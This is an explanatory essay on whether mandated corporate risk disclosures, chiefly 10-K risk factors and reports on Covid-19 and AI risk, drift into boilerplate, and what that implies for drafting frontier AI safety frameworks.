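# Do mandated corporate disclosures turn into boilerplate, and what does that mean for AI safety frameworks?

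## What is a mandated disclosure, and when does it count as boilerplate?

A mandated disclosure is information that a law or contract requires a company to publish or hand over, such as its accounts or the calorie counts on a restaurant menu. Many mandates require a company to describe in prose its risks and how it manages them. Critics have long complained that much of this prose is boilerplate, meaning text so generic that it could appear unchanged in another company's document.

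*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives an example of a regulator objecting to a generic disclosure. Eagle Materials, an American supplier of building materials, said in its annual report for 2009 that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, found this too broad and could not see why the risk "would be unique to you and your business".

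### Disclosure as a form of regulation

A disclosure law requires a company to reveal certain information but leaves its other conduct up to the company, in the hope that other people will press it to change. Most regulation instead sets conduct directly. A government bans a substance or requires a safety device, then checks that companies comply. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes disclosure as a cycle. The company publishes information, and readers see it, understand it and let it change what they buy or whom they trust. The company then notices their reaction and changes its practices.

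Any of these steps can fail. Readers may not care, or may have no alternative to switch to. Companies may improve only what they have to report. For example, hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Occasionally, companies improve before the public or the press responds, as when some chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution began to cut it.

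Weil and colleagues also say that a government should choose a tool other than disclosure when no agreed metrics exist, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They say the same for cases where uneven reactions to disclosure would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, so they would prefer a ban on mercury in food to a label. They do not discuss AI, but their warning about metrics seems to apply to it, since methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are new and experts dispute them.

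### Four regimes and a newcomer

The evidence covering the longest period comes from the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the SEC. Since December 2005, the SEC has required the 10-K to include a risk factors section, which lists the most significant things that make the company a risky investment. The rule requires companies only to describe these risks in words, so they have wide discretion over what they write.

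In Britain, section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires larger businesses to publish a modern slavery statement every year. In it, a business must either describe what it has done to keep forced labour out of its operations and supply chains or state that it has done nothing.

Climate-risk reporting covers how a warming climate and the move away from fossil fuels could affect a company's business. It was largely voluntary at first, but several governments have since made it compulsory.

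Rules that the SEC adopted in 2023 require listed companies to make two kinds of cybersecurity disclosure. A company must report a serious cyber incident soon after judging it to be material, meaning important to investors, and must describe each year how it manages cyber risk in general. The regime is a useful comparison because it covers both specific events and a standing process.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. Laws now require some developers to do so, and US federal contracts might come to require it as well. The record of older disclosure regimes matters because companies and regulators are still settling what an acceptable framework looks like, and drafting habits may be easier to shape now than later. This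 last point is an inference from corporate reporting, not a finding about AI developers.

### Four complaints under one name

People who call a disclosure boilerplate may mean that it is non-specific (with few names, places, dates or amounts), that it uses standard wording that many companies share, that it repeats the company's text from last year, or that it is too long. These properties often occur together, but none implies the others.

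A disclosure can be both standardised and specific, as when every bank in a country reports its capital reserves in the same prescribed sentence but with its own figure. A page of vague warnings that a lawyer drafts from scratch is non-specific, even if it resembles nobody else's. Repetition may be honest, since a company whose only factory is still on the same flood plain has good reason to repeat the warning. Length may come from padding or from facts. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, expected longer reports to be more informative, other things being equal, so they counted only the words outside boilerplate sentences.

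The difference between non-specific and standardised language matters most for reading the research, because scholars have used each as a stand-in for boilerplate. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) measured both in the risk factors of US companies and found a correlation of only 22 percent. A reported rise in "boilerplate" may therefore be a rise in either one. Under the definition used here, non-specific wording would let a passage be moved to another company's document, while standardised wording is evidence that other companies already use it.

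### Three measures, worked on two passages

Specificity is the easiest property to put into a formula:

specificity = number of specific entities ÷ total number of words

Hope and colleagues use software to count seven kinds of entity: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. To check the software, they asked accounting students to rate 95 risk-factor sections by hand. The students' ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the software's.

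To measure standardisation, Lang and Stice-Lawrence look for four-word phrases that recur across the reports of a company's home country, and flag every sentence that contains one:

standardised share = words in flagged sentences ÷ total number of words

Repetition calls for a comparison with last year's text. The usual tool is cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts. Let u be the list for this year and v the list for last year:

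similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies this year's count of each word by last year's count and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists of counts, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The score ranges from 0, for two texts with no word in common, to 1, for two texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

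A vague disclosure about suppliers might read, "We depend on key suppliers. Any disruption could have a material adverse effect on our business." A specific one might read, "We buy 80% of our valves from Norvik in Bergen. A closure there could have a material adverse effect on our business." Suppose "a material adverse effect" is the only phrase in either passage that most peers also use.

Suppose also that last year's vague passage was "Our operations rely on important vendors. An interruption may materially harm our results." Last year's specific passage was the same as this year's, except that the figure was 60%.

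| | Vague passage | Specific passage |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16 | 22 |
| Specificity | 0 ÷ 16 = 0 | 3 ÷ 22 = 0.14 |
| Standardised share | 11 ÷ 16 = 69% | 12 ÷ 22 = 55% |
| Similarity with last year | 4 ÷ √(18 × 15) = 0.24 | 25 ÷ 26 = 0.96 |

Specificity clearly distinguishes the passages. For comparison, real risk-factor sections in Hope and colleagues' sample averaged 0.054, or about five entities per hundred words. The standardised share distinguishes the passages much less well. It counts more than half of the specific passage as standardised because a useful fact appears next to a stock phrase.

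Measuring similarity gives the wrong result for both passages. The vague one appears heavily revised, although a reader learns nothing new from it, and the specific one appears almost unchanged, although the company has become much more dependent on a single supplier. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) uses a different test, which counts a sentence as repeated only if it shares eight consecutive words with last year's report. The sentence about valves would count as new on that test, because every run of eight words in it includes the changed figure.

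### What the scores leave out

None of these formulas can detect a lie. A filing that says Norvik supplies 80% of the valves gets the same specificity score even if the true figure is 20%. Hope and colleagues assume that a company can disclose details or withhold them but cannot invent them. That assumption may be tolerable for documents that expose a company to lawsuits, but it is less safe where nobody checks. They also point out that specific claims are easier to verify afterwards.

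Shared wording can help readers. If other companies all describe a control in the same sentence, a company that departs from it stands out. Dyer and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether standardised or customised text serves readers better in a given setting. The body that sets US accounting standards uses comparability as its test, which means that like things should look alike and different things should look different. Measuring shared phrases doesn't show whether the practices they describe were alike.

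The results also depend on where researchers set their thresholds. Lang and Stice-Lawrence flag phrases that appear in at least 60% of a country's reports but drop those that appear in more than 80%, because the most common phrases were connectives such as "as a result of" or wording that regulation had prompted. On average, they classed about 7% of a report's words as boilerplate. Dyer and colleagues used a threshold of 75% of all companies in a year and classed 29% of the median 10-K as boilerplate. The samples also differ (one is non-US and the other is American), so some of the gap may be real, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

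For these reasons, researchers also look for signs that a disclosure is informative, meaning that it tells readers something true about this particular company that they did not already know. Readers may act on what they learn, so share prices may move when the document appears, trading may pick up, or analysts may forecast better. Hope and colleagues found stronger market reactions to more specific risk factors. They measured the size of the price movement, not its direction, because clearer news about a risk can push a price either way.

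Whether a disclosure counts as boilerplate can depend on which readers we consider. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, studied the part of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results. Stock prices responded more strongly to filings when companies had revised this section more, but Brown and Tucker found no matching change in analysts' earnings forecasts.

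A missing price reaction is harder to interpret, because the text may hold nothing new or investors may not have read it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter wrote that further charges over one of its infusion pumps were possible. In the next one, published in February 2010, it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. About two months later, newspapers reported a regulatory clampdown on such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around those reports. Across US companies from 1995 to 2014, Cohen and colleagues also found that changes in the text predicted later returns and even bankruptcies, although prices did not move on the day of filing.

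If a company's share price moves in response to a disclosure, that is decent evidence that the disclosure was informative, but the lack of a reaction is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Price tests are also of limited use for modern slavery statements and AI safety frameworks, because these are meant for campaigners, customers and officials as well as investors.

### Drift, or generic from the start

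Drift here means that disclosures start out informative and become less so over time. If a regime's disclosures are vague ten years after the law took effect, they may have drifted, or they may have been generic from the first year.

The two hypotheses predict different patterns over time. If disclosures drift into boilerplate, specificity starts high and falls, companies keep last year's text even when their business has changed, and readers react less each year. If disclosures were generic from the start, specificity is low in the first year and stays low. Data from a single year can't distinguish between the hypotheses, however large the sample.

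Even in a long series, average specificity can fall without any company's text getting worse, if the duty spreads to companies for which the risk hardly matters. Researchers therefore need to follow the same companies over time. Informativeness is also an imperfect test, because a true account of a stable risk teaches a regular reader less in its second year than in its first, through no fault of the company. Brown and Tucker offer a way around this problem by treating text as suspicious when it barely changes after something significant has changed at the company.

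In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen transparency policies and concluded that such systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had well-organised users, benefited at least some of the disclosing companies, and produced content that people could understand. This is some reason to expect mandated disclosures to drift toward boilerplate, but the cases range from financial accounts to car safety ratings, and the study assessed whole systems rather than the quality of companies' prose.

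Whether disclosures drift into boilerplate or are generic from the start affects where lawmakers should focus when regulating AI safety frameworks. If drift is the main danger, early frameworks may be fairly good, and the law should focus on updates and later reviews. If companies write generically from the start, the details the law requires in the first document matter more. This is again an inference from other industries. Both patterns may also occur at once. If a few developers are candid at first and the rest never are, an average across all of them would hide the difference.

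## Have the risk-factor sections of US annual reports become boilerplate?

The risk-factor section of the 10-K is a good place to look for drift toward boilerplate, because thousands of companies have written one every year since the end of 2005. The evidence suggests that the average section was vague from the start and has become somewhat less informative since. Investors can still learn from these sections, mainly from companies that write specifically and from passages that change from year to year.

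### The rule and its revisions

Before December 2005, the SEC required risk factors only in the documents companies file before selling securities to the public, though some companies voluntarily included similar warnings in their annual reports. The SEC then extended the requirement to annual reports and told companies to avoid generic risks. It had to repeat that instruction after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Hope and colleagues recount that by 2010 SEC staff were sending many comment letters (which question a filing and ask for changes) about risk factors they considered generic.

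In 2020 the SEC amended the rule, which is now Item 105 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for the descriptive parts of company filings. Companies previously had to disclose "the most significant" risks and now must disclose "material" ones. They must group the risks under headings and put any that would apply to investments in general at the end, under "General Risk Factors". Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the current wording discourages but does not forbid listing risks that any other company could list too.

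The SEC also now requires companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of up to two pages, to help readers cope with the length. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes research on an alternative, which is to add two-way links between each risk and the lines of the accounts it could affect.

These amendments do not seem to have solved the problem. A year later, the accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California (2021) reviewed companies' risk factors and advised companies to make more use of their existing internal risk management. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has complained that the section is now one of the longest in the 10-K, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. This is his impression, not a measurement, but he reads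 comments from both companies and investors.

### How generic the average section is

The IRRC Institute (2016), a research body for investors, examined the risk factors of 50 large companies. It found them repetitive and often generic, with little to help an investor judge which risks mattered most to the company. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* gives more detail on the study, which covered the five largest listed companies in each of ten industries. The most common risks were competition, global markets and regulation, which companies often discussed generically. When a company mentioned how it was reducing a risk or how the risk had changed, it usually spent only a few words or a sentence on it. Cybersecurity was the exception, as companies explained more fully how large the risk was and how they managed it.

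Human readers can judge meaning, which word counts don't measure. But fifty very large companies are a poor guide to the typical company, especially since Hope and colleagues found that larger companies write slightly less specific risk factors. A single review also can't show whether the text was better ten years earlier.

Dyer and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. They used software to sort the text into topics by which words tend to occur together, and measured the text on each topic separately. The table compares risk factors with statements about internal controls (a company's safeguards against errors in its accounts) and with all text not written in response to a particular SEC or accounting rule.

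| Median | Risk factors | Internal controls | Text outside compliance topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in sentences with standard phrases | 29% | 87% | 23% |
| Share of words in sentences that partly repeat last year's report | 86% | 90% | 65% |
| Specific entities per 1,000 words | 14 | 26 | 54 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1 | 4 | 19 |

Risk factors contain only slightly more standard wording than ordinary text, but only about a quarter as many specific details. The usual complaint that they are boilerplate is therefore right about their vagueness, but companies seem mostly to write the vague warnings in their own words. For example, the paragraph that the software picked to represent the topic could appear in almost any company's report. It warns that the company depends on its managers and technical staff, that competition for such people is intense, and that losing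 them could harm the business.

Hope and colleagues found a similar gap using a different counting method. Risk-factor sections in their sample scored 0.05 for specificity, compared with 0.19 for the rest of the 10-K. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.11), so companies with vague risk factors were not much vaguer than others in the rest of the filing.

### Whether it has become worse

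The 10-K as a whole has become longer and vaguer. Dyer and colleagues found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. (NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* reports more than sixfold growth between 1995 and 2014. The estimates may differ because Dyer and colleagues exclude exhibits and other material.) Dyer and colleagues also found that the number of words in standardised sentences roughly tripled, as did the number in sentences that partly repeated the previous year's. After they adjusted for company size, losses and other characteristics, mentions of specific entities fell by about 0.74 per 1,000 words each year, or about 12 over the whole period, compared with an average of 52.

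The average specificity of 10-Ks could have fallen without risk factors becoming vaguer. Three topics account for nearly all the growth in length: fair values (estimates of what assets would fetch on the market), which added about 4,300 words to the median report, internal controls, which added 2,200, and risk factors, which added 2,100. Text on all three is less specific than the rest of the 10-K, so adding more of it would lower the average even if no existing paragraph became vaguer. The specificity figures for each topic also pool all the years, so they can't show whether companies wrote vaguer risk factors in 2013 than in 2006. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, likewise warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a high-level study.

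Dyer and colleagues make a fairly good case that the SEC's rule caused much of the growth in risk text. The amount rose gradually until 2004, jumped in 2005 when the requirement arrived, and then rose gradually again. They also looked at 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the rule. These reports contained almost no risk text, and the amount did not increase. Foreign companies differ in many other ways, so this is not a clean experiment, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only American reports in that year.

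The requirement had its largest effect on companies with less to report. Dyer and colleagues ranked companies by how much their share prices fluctuated. The most volatile fifth had already been describing their risks voluntarily and added relatively little when disclosure became compulsory in 2005. The least volatile fifth had mostly not described theirs, and they added a lot. Their text was more standardised, more repetitive and less specific than the volatile group's, so their risk-factor sections were generic from the start.

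Not every disclosure requirement had this result. When new accounting rules required more text about fair values, companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, added more than twice as much as companies with few. The quality of the writing did not differ consistently between the two groups. Dyer and colleagues think these rules gave companies more freedom to say little when fair values were not material to them.

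Hope and colleagues provide the most useful yearly figures on risk factors alone. The average section grew 44%, from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while specificity fell about 6%, from 0.056 to 0.052. Companies added specific details, but they added other words slightly faster. The mix of companies changed from year to year, so this small decline may not reflect what any one company did. Most of the gap between risk factors and the rest of the 10-K already existed in the first year.

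Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, measured how informative the disclosures were instead of how specific, and found stronger signs of drift toward boilerplate. In 2006–2008, share, option and bond prices all reacted when companies disclosed unexpected risks. In 2009–2014, the reactions were significantly weaker.

The decline in informativeness came from newly added risk factors, not from recycled text. In the option and bond markets, it also came from risk factors that companies had dropped. Repeated text may have had little informativeness to lose, since investors have little reason to react to a paragraph they have already seen. New risk factors would become less informative if companies had begun to add warnings out of caution, without any real change in their business.

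But the study had no comparison group, and the earlier period was unusual. The section was new, and a financial crisis gave investors strong reason to care about risk. They may have read less closely once markets calmed down. Beatty and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the disclosures with the Altman Z-score, which estimates a company's bankruptcy risk from its accounts. The disclosures became less closely related to this score as well, and the score does not depend on investors' attention. The decline in informativeness looks real, but its cause remains uncertain, because I would expect some weakening in a recovery anyway, when fewer companies are in danger.

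### What investors can still learn

Riskier companies write more about risk. Hope and colleagues summarise a 2014 study in which Campbell, Chen and colleagues counted risk-related words in risk-factor sections. Companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt, and companies with volatile share prices wrote more about risks specific to them. Companies that used more risk words also had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier volatility. In Dyer and colleagues' figures, a company whose daily returns had a standard deviation one percentage point higher wrote about 12% more risk text.

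These results concern the amount of text, and a company could match its word count to its risks while still writing vaguely. Hope and colleagues therefore asked whether specific wording adds anything. They reprint one section that scored high for specificity and one that scored low. In the high-scoring section, a maker of parts for heavy trucks and buses reported contaminated soil and groundwater at its plant in Portland, Oregon, and stated how much it had set aside for the problem. In the low-scoring one, Tennant, which makes cleaning machines, wrote that it bought some components from a single supplier but named neither.

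Across 14,865 filings from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved slightly more when risk factors were more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with 0.08 percentage points more price movement over the three days around the filing, compared with an average movement of 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, though the evidence for that was weaker. The specific details that mattered most were sums of money and dates.

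Something other than the wording may be moving the price. A company with a contaminated factory has something concrete to write about, and investors may be reacting to the contamination. Hope and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by controlling for the company's size, debts, recent earnings news and much else. They also looked at changes from one year to the next and found that reactions grew when a company's disclosure became more specific, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between companies.

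Their third check was a placebo test, in which they used each company's 2006 specificity score to "predict" price reactions in 2001–2004, before the section was compulsory. If the score merely reflected some lasting feature of the company, it should have predicted reactions in those years too. It had no statistically significant predictive power. However, the sample was less than a third as large as in the main test, and the margin of error implied by the published figures includes the effect found there, so the result is less reassuring than it first appears. None of the checks rules out the possibility that a new event made a company's text more specific and moved its share price in the same year.

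Hope and colleagues also studied analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to give three valuations for each share: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. The distance between the last two shows how uncertain the analyst was:

spread = (bull case − bear case) ÷ base case

Analysts who understand a company's risks should set wider spreads for shares whose prices end up further from the base case. Among the fifth of companies with the least specific risk factors, a spread 10 percentage points wider went with a forecasting error only about 0.5 points larger, which could easily be chance. Among the most specific fifth, the error was about 1.6 points larger. Analysts seem to have judged their own uncertainty better when companies gave specific information. The sample was small, with 627 observations from one bank, and companies that write specifically may be easier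 to understand for other reasons.

Cohen and colleagues looked instead at changes in the text. They built a portfolio by buying shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and betting against companies whose reports had changed a lot. The most profitable version earned 1.88 percentage points a month more than standard risk models would predict. Changes to the risk-factor section were especially informative about later returns.

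A change in the text can be informative about a company's later troubles without causing them. It may be informative even when the new wording is vague, because if leaving last year's text alone is easiest, a company that rewrites it may have a reason.

### How the findings fit together

Even if the average risk-factor section is generic, the differences between sections can be informative. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the most specific tenth of sections scored at least 0.09 on specificity, and the least specific tenth scored 0.02 or less. Utilities averaged 0.072 and retailers 0.043. But industry, year and a long list of company characteristics together explained only about 10% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably reflects what had happened to each company and how much it chose to reveal.

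The same applies to changes over time. If 86% of the words in a 6,000-word section are in sentences that partly repeat last year's, about 850 words are in sentences that don't. This rough calculation combines figures from two studies, but it shows how a mostly repetitive section can still contain a page or two of new material each year. A reader who starts at the top will probably conclude that the document is boilerplate, but comparing it with last year's version would show them the new part.

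The findings of Beatty and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Beatty and colleagues found that new risk factors had become less informative, while Cohen and colleagues found that changes were valuable. Timing may explain part of the difference, since most of Cohen and colleagues' sample predates the decline. Weak price reactions are also poor evidence that there was nothing to learn, as the Baxter case showed. Beatty and colleagues' bankruptcy result is more troubling because it suggests that the typical new warning had become a poorer guide to the company's condition, though large revisions might still be a useful signal.

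These studies support the view that some risk factors are informative, but they give much less support to the claim that forcing vague companies to be specific would help investors. The companies chose how specific to be, and those with the most to disclose may have chosen to be more specific. Companies that spent more on research and development (R&D) wrote less specifically, probably because details can help competitors. Hope and colleagues found no link between specificity and market reactions among companies that spent anything on R&D. Requiring those companies to add names and figures might produce useful facts, or it might produce harmless ones that only raise their specificity scores.

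### What the SEC may change next

As an SEC commissioner in 2005, Atkins helped introduce the requirement that he now wants to cut back. He has described risk factors as "written by lawyers for lawyers", because companies list every general hazard they can think of to protect themselves against lawsuits. In February 2026 he and a senior colleague suggested a standardised set of baseline risks and some protection from liability as remedies, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*.

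By then, Atkins had invited public comments on the parts of Regulation S-K that do not concern executive pay, including Item 105. *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* set a deadline of 13 April 2026. Companies and industry groups asked for new safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that investors objected. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability".

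On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed an overhaul of its executive pay disclosure rules, which WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the most sweeping since 2006. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have proposed new wording for Item 105, the risk-factor rule, so the 2020 version still applies.

If most companies' warnings about competition or the loss of key staff give investors no information, moving them from the 10-K to a standard list of baseline risks would make the remaining text easier to find and read. But a company that relied on the list could no longer send investors a signal by dropping one of those risks from its 10-K. Beatty and colleagues' results imply that option and bond prices once reacted when a company dropped a risk factor.

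## Do disclosures about a new risk start out specific and then fade?

The risk-factor section became compulsory in 2005, but most of the risks it covered were not new. Covid-19 and artificial intelligence (AI) show more clearly how disclosures develop, because few companies had listed either as a risk before 2020. Most companies described both in general terms from the start. There is also evidence that Covid-19 disclosures got worse over time, because companies left the text unchanged as the facts changed.

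### Covid-19: a few specific leaders and many followers

Some of the first US companies to mention the coronavirus linked it to their own business. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, searched the filings of 3,644 listed companies from January to May 2020 for words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". Moderna mentioned the virus on 22 January in connection with developing a vaccine, and Starbucks on 28 January in connection with its operations in China. The legal blog Cooley PubCo (2020) reports from the same study that 0.7% of companies had mentioned the virus by the end of January, 22% by the end of February and 99.6% by 29 May.

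General wording appeared within weeks. By 25 February, more than 250 companies had mentioned the coronavirus in the risk disclosures of their 10-Ks, according to Bloomberg Law's *"Factoring" In Coronavirus Risk Disclosures, Revisited* (2020). Bloomberg Government's *"Factor" in Coronavirus Risks in Company Disclosures* described many of the early mentions as general. For example, the oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources added "the recent coronavirus" to a list of hazards that already included terrorism and vandalism. Leggett & Platt, which makes parts for beds and furniture, instead described how the outbreak could affect its supply chain, labour and transport. Pioneer's approach seems to have been more typical. Taylor's *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (2020) reports that generic disclaimers were the most common form of early disclosure, at 59%.

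In *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard followed the text for much longer, examining the quarterly and annual reports of about 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. In conclusions quoted by the law firm Allen Matkins, they found across a range of measures that companies copied the earliest disclosures in a "follow the leader" pattern, which produced considerable boilerplate. Companies were then slow to change this text, "even when the facts on the ground have evolved". Choi and colleagues think companies write an individual disclosure only when it benefits them beyond satisfying the SEC.

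A copied disclosure can still be informative, since two restaurant chains under the same lockdown could honestly use the same sentence. Companies' slowness to update their disclosures is harder to excuse, because the pandemic changed greatly between 2020 and 2023.

Companies revised their Covid-19 disclosures early in the pandemic. *Covid-19 Risk Factors* (2020) describes a law firm's survey of 75 companies' reports for the second quarter of 2020. Of these, 97% included a Covid-19 risk factor, and about two-thirds had updated it, though the updates tended to cover the same few topics. Revision seems to have slowed later, when there was less pressure to keep up with the news.

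Reviews of large companies' 10-Ks suggest that much of the text about Covid-19 ended up under "General Risk Factors", the heading for risks that are not particular to the company. Covid-19 was still among the most common risks under that heading in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023), and again a year later in the Forum's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*.

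Companies have also been slow to update their disclosures about risks other than Covid-19. After the United States changed its tariffs in 2025, large companies made few changes to their risk factors, according to the Forum's *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (2026).

The Covid-19 record therefore fits both hypotheses about boilerplate. Most of the text was generic from the start, and it then became less informative as companies repeated it unchanged. A measure of specificity would miss this decline, because an unchanged paragraph gets the same score every year.

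### AI risk in US annual reports

Mentions of AI spread through companies' risk factors over several years instead of a few months. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. They checked 385 of the matches by hand, and all but two were about AI.

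The increase was steeper among the largest companies. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

About 26% of all companies in the larger study mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the section that describes their business. This resembles what happened in 2005, when the companies with the least volatile share prices added the most risk text. Some of these AI warnings may still be well founded, because a company that doesn't use AI can be exposed to it through a competitor or fraudster who does.

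Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings for 2024. Their sample combined the ten largest US technology companies with two random groups, one of companies that had only just begun to list AI as a risk. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. Many companies gave little or no detail about how they were reducing the risks. Meta, for example, wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services". Cognizant, an IT services company, gave somewhat more detail, writing that new AI applications need heavy spending on tests for security, accuracy and bias, and that this spending could reduce its profits.

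None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The 10-K is for investors, so it may be the wrong place to look for such risks.

The study gives good evidence that companies mention AI risk far more often than they used to. It can't show whether their wording became more or less specific, because the researchers read only one year's filings closely and did not measure boilerplate systematically.

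### Three grades of AI risk disclosure in UK annual reports

Unlike the American study, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) graded the wording of AI risk disclosures from every year it covered. Jaworski and Sutton collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. They used a language model to find passages about AI risk and assign each passage one of three grades.

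| Grade | What the passage contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | No particular risk and no concrete response | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | A particular kind of risk, but no concrete response | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | A specific risk and a concrete response, such as a budget, a control or a deadline | A company has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a stated date |

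Each report then received the grade that most of its risk passages had, or the higher grade in a tie. The last column of the next table shows approximately how many of the reports that mentioned AI risk were substantive.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports graded substantive on AI risk | Substantive share of reports that mention AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 11% |
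| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% | 11% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% | 10% |

The fall from 18% to 10% after 2022 is weak evidence of drift, because the 2022 figure represents only about 16 of 89 reports. If the model had graded seven of those 16 one level lower, the share would have matched the 2025 share. From 2023 to 2025 the share barely changed, although the number of reports that mentioned AI risk more than tripled. The companies that began mentioning it in those years seem to have written about as generally as the earlier ones.

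However, the set of companies in the figures changes from year to year, so vaguer disclosures from newcomers may be hiding an improvement among the early companies, or more specific ones may be hiding a decline.

In 2025, 78.5% of the reports that mentioned AI risk were rated moderate and 11.0% were rated boilerplate. The typical company therefore identified a kind of risk but did not explain what it was doing about it. The share that is boilerplate in the ordinary sense is probably higher, since the example of a moderate passage about regulation could appear unchanged in many other companies' reports.

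Companies were more forthcoming about how they used AI, and 33.8% of the reports that described the company's own use were substantive. This suggests that companies can give details in an annual report when they want to. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a passage about risk had to describe both a problem and a response to earn the top grade.

Jaworski and Sutton also looked for harm that AI had already caused. After checking the model's results by hand, they found descriptions of actual incidents in only four of the 9,821 reports.

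### How far to trust the grades

The share of reports with at least one substantive passage may be higher than 4.3%, because a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate. This grading rule could also hide an improvement. If British companies now write more about AI in each report, as American ones do, other passages are more likely to outnumber a single substantive one.

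Jaworski and Sutton tested the model against one person's labels for 474 passages from 15 companies. No second person labelled the passages, so there is no way to know how often two careful readers would have agreed. Passages were reviewed again where the person's label differed from the model's, and seeing the model's answer may have influenced the final decision.

They measured agreement by comparing the two sets of labels for each passage:

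agreement = labels that both chose ÷ labels that either chose

If the person chose only "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "reputation", the agreement would be 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The average score for the ten categories of risk was also 0.33. The average was 0.73 for the simpler question of whether a passage was about risk, the use of AI, a supplier or something else. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, but about 18% of those it labelled as risk were not.

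The biggest weakness is that Jaworski and Sutton give no agreement score for the three grades. They say the line between "moderate" and "substantive" is subjective. The test passages came only from large companies' 2023 and 2024 reports, so the test doesn't measure how well the model graded reports from small companies or earlier years.

These problems hardly weaken the finding that mentions of AI risk have risen sharply, but the exact figure of 4.3% is much less certain. The lack of a trend since 2023 is probably more reliable than that figure, because the same model graded every year and a consistent bias would affect all years alike.

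### Whether companies revise the text after an incident

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the SEC filings that the companies involved made before and after. In 845 cases, the company disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident.

In 45% of these cases, the company left the relevant passage unchanged in its next filing. In another 44%, it changed the wording but added nothing about the risk. It added information about the type of risk in 8%, and referred to the technology, product or harm involved in 2.7%. In the remaining 1%, the company reported the incident itself. One exception was Tesla, which revised its warning in July 2022, after a fatal crash, to name its Full Self-Driving feature.

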